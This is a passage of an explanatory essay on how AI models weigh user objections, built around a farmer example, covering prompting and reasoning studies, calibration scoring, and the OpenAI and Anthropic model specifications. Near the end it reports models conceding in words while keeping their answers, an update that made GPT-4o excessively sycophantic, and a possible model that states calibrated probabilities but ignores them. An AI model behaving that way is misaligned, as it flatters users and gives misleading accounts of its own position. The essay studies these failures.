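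Five prompts that asked for an immediate answer mostly improved either resistance or receptivity while reducing the other. On a broad test of knowledge, the prompt that raised resistance most raised it by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another prompt, written to improve both, told the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. A rule like that would work especially badly for the farmer, who can't give his reason.

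Reasoning step by step improved both measures, but only in subjects where a model could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics:

| Subjects | Resistance without reasoning | Resistance with reasoning | Receptivity without reasoning | Receptivity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model can work out | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Answers it has to recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

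The objections came from scripted AI models, so the results apply to human users only by analogy. Still, the explanation should hold for the farmer too. A correct claim and a wrong one can look identical in the conversation, and a model can tell them apart only with information from somewhere else. It can get that information by reasoning if the claim is about a sum, but not if the claim is about whether a field is wet.

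### What to do with an objection the model cannot assess

Hussain and Nielbo expect looking something up or using a tool to help where reasoning fails, but they haven't tested this. The farmer example shows how much these steps could help.

Suppose again that the model doesn't know whether the farmer belongs to the half whose objections are informative or the half who object at random. His objection then raises the chance that the plan is bad to one in three. With the same payoffs as before, the model should plant only if that chance is below one in four.

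The model could ask the farmer in how many of the last ten years the lower half of his field had standing water in May, and what happened when he planted anyway. It would withdraw the plan if his answers showed that his objections were informative, and keep it if they showed that they were not.

The model can ask him for a prediction. He might say that a hole dug in the lower half today will have water in it tomorrow. Suppose this would happen 90% of the time if the ground were too wet to plant, and 10% of the time if it were not. Water in the hole would then raise the chance that the plan is bad to 82%, and a dry hole would lower it to 5%. He doesn't have to explain anything, and the result adds to his record for next time.

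The model could check a soil map, which might mark the lower half as poorly drained, but maps often leave out small areas. Suppose the map would show wet soil there in 30% of cases where the plan is bad and 10% of cases where it is good. The chance of a bad plan would then be 60% if the map showed wet soil and 28% if it didn't. Both are above one in four, so the map wouldn't change the decision, though a record of newly laid drainage pipes might.

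The farmer could run an easy test by pressing soil from several parts of the lower half between his thumb and finger, or by taking moisture readings. If the test settled the question, he could again plant only when the ground was fit.

| Response to the objection | Average value, before costs |
|---|---|
| Plant anyway | −3.3 |
| Withdraw the plan | 0 |
| Look at the soil map, then decide | 0 |
| Learn which kind of farmer he is, then decide | 1.2 |
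| Check his prediction, then decide | 5.0 |
| Run a test that settles the question | 6.7 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a model shouldn't ask questions just to appear attentive. A question is worth asking if some possible answer would change the plan and the expected gain outweighs the harm from the delay. A vague answer, like a poor explanation, would be only weak evidence that the farmer is wrong.

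### Rewarding questions and honest doubt

None of the training methods described so far rewarded a model for asking the user questions. SMART rewards a step of reasoning that reduces uncertainty, and a developer could extend that reward to questions, with a small penalty for each question asked. The model would then learn to ask the farmer about past springs when his answer was likely to help, and to stop asking when it wasn't.

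Such training would need someone to answer the model's questions. Another AI model could play the farmer if the developer gave it a hidden fact, such as that the lower half of the field is wet. That would teach the model being trained to ask for private information. Tacit knowledge would be harder to simulate, because the model playing the farmer would need both his skill at judging wet ground and his difficulty in explaining it. Real conversations with people whose predictions later proved right or wrong would be better, but collecting them would take at least a season.

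A developer could reward calibrated doubt more directly. A model is calibrated if the plans it gives a 30% chance of being bad turn out bad 30% of the time. One common scoring rule penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a bad plan as 1 and a good plan as 0:

*penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²*

When the reliable farmer objects, the plan is bad about 53% of the time. A model that leaves its estimate at 20% has an average penalty of 0.36, and one that raises it to 100% has a penalty of 0.47. An estimate of 53% gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.25. The same rule therefore discourages both undervaluing the objection and sycophancy, and the farmer doesn't need to give a reason.

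Calibration isn't enough, because a model can be calibrated and still ignore every objection. Since 20% of the plans are bad, a model that gave every plan a 20% chance of being bad would be perfectly calibrated across all of them, with an average penalty of 0.16. A model that used the farmer's objections and silences correctly would average about 0.10. Training has to reward the model for telling good plans from bad ones, as this rule does, and has to include enough cases where what a person says helps it do so.

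These calculations show what a reward should favour, but they don't show that training with it would work. In Arnold and colleagues' urn game, scoring the estimates backfired for one model when it never saw the outcomes. The farmer's model would therefore probably need to be told each June whether the lower half had drained.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI also publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Spec around five values. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about.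 By that standard, a model advising the farmer should tell him that it has no data from the lower half of his field.

Under the Spec, a model that disagrees with a user should raise consequences the user may have overlooked but leave the decision to them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model could therefore tell the farmer that a long delay would reduce his yield, but it should not plant against his wishes.

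That passage establishes who decides, but it gives no guidance on how much the model should believe the farmer. It concerns what a user wants, whereas the farmer and the model both want a good crop and disagree about whether the ground will drain. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. Memories could also help with the factual question, since a model that remembered the farmer's earlier forecasts could use them to judge how reliable he is. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

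Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on that vision. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The farmer's case depends on how often people like him are right, and neither approach can supply that number.

Both companies admit that their models can fall short of these documents. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) describes an earlier example, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic although the Spec at the time explicitly discouraged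 sycophancy. To measure how well its models follow the Spec, OpenAI has since built a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

### Humility that changes only the wording

Training could teach a model to sound humble without changing what it does. If human raters reward modest phrasing, a model could learn to tell the farmer that he knows his land best but still recommend planting the whole field this week, as it would have without the training.

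Models sometimes concede in words but keep their answers. In *Room to Reconsider*, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its longer replies to one set of questions with a concession, such as "You're right" or an apology, but it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. A user who read only the openings would think the model had changed its answer far more often than it had.

Gentle wording can also hide a disagreement that the user needs to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false claims in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. When models disagreed, they tended to do so indirectly and to mix in affirmation. A study with 300 people found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct their misconceptions. If a contractor had drained the lower half with pipes last autumn, a reply that praised the farmer's experience and only briefly mentioned the pipes might leave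 him waiting for the ground to dry when it already had.

This objection is weaker against SMART, because Beigi and colleagues scored the models' answers, not their tone. It applies more strongly to training for calibrated doubt, since a model could learn to state accurate probabilities but ignore them when planning. With the payoffs in the farmer example, a model that puts the chance of a bad plan at 53% should not send out the planter. A test could record the model's stated probability and its plan before and after someone objects, and check whether the two changed together.
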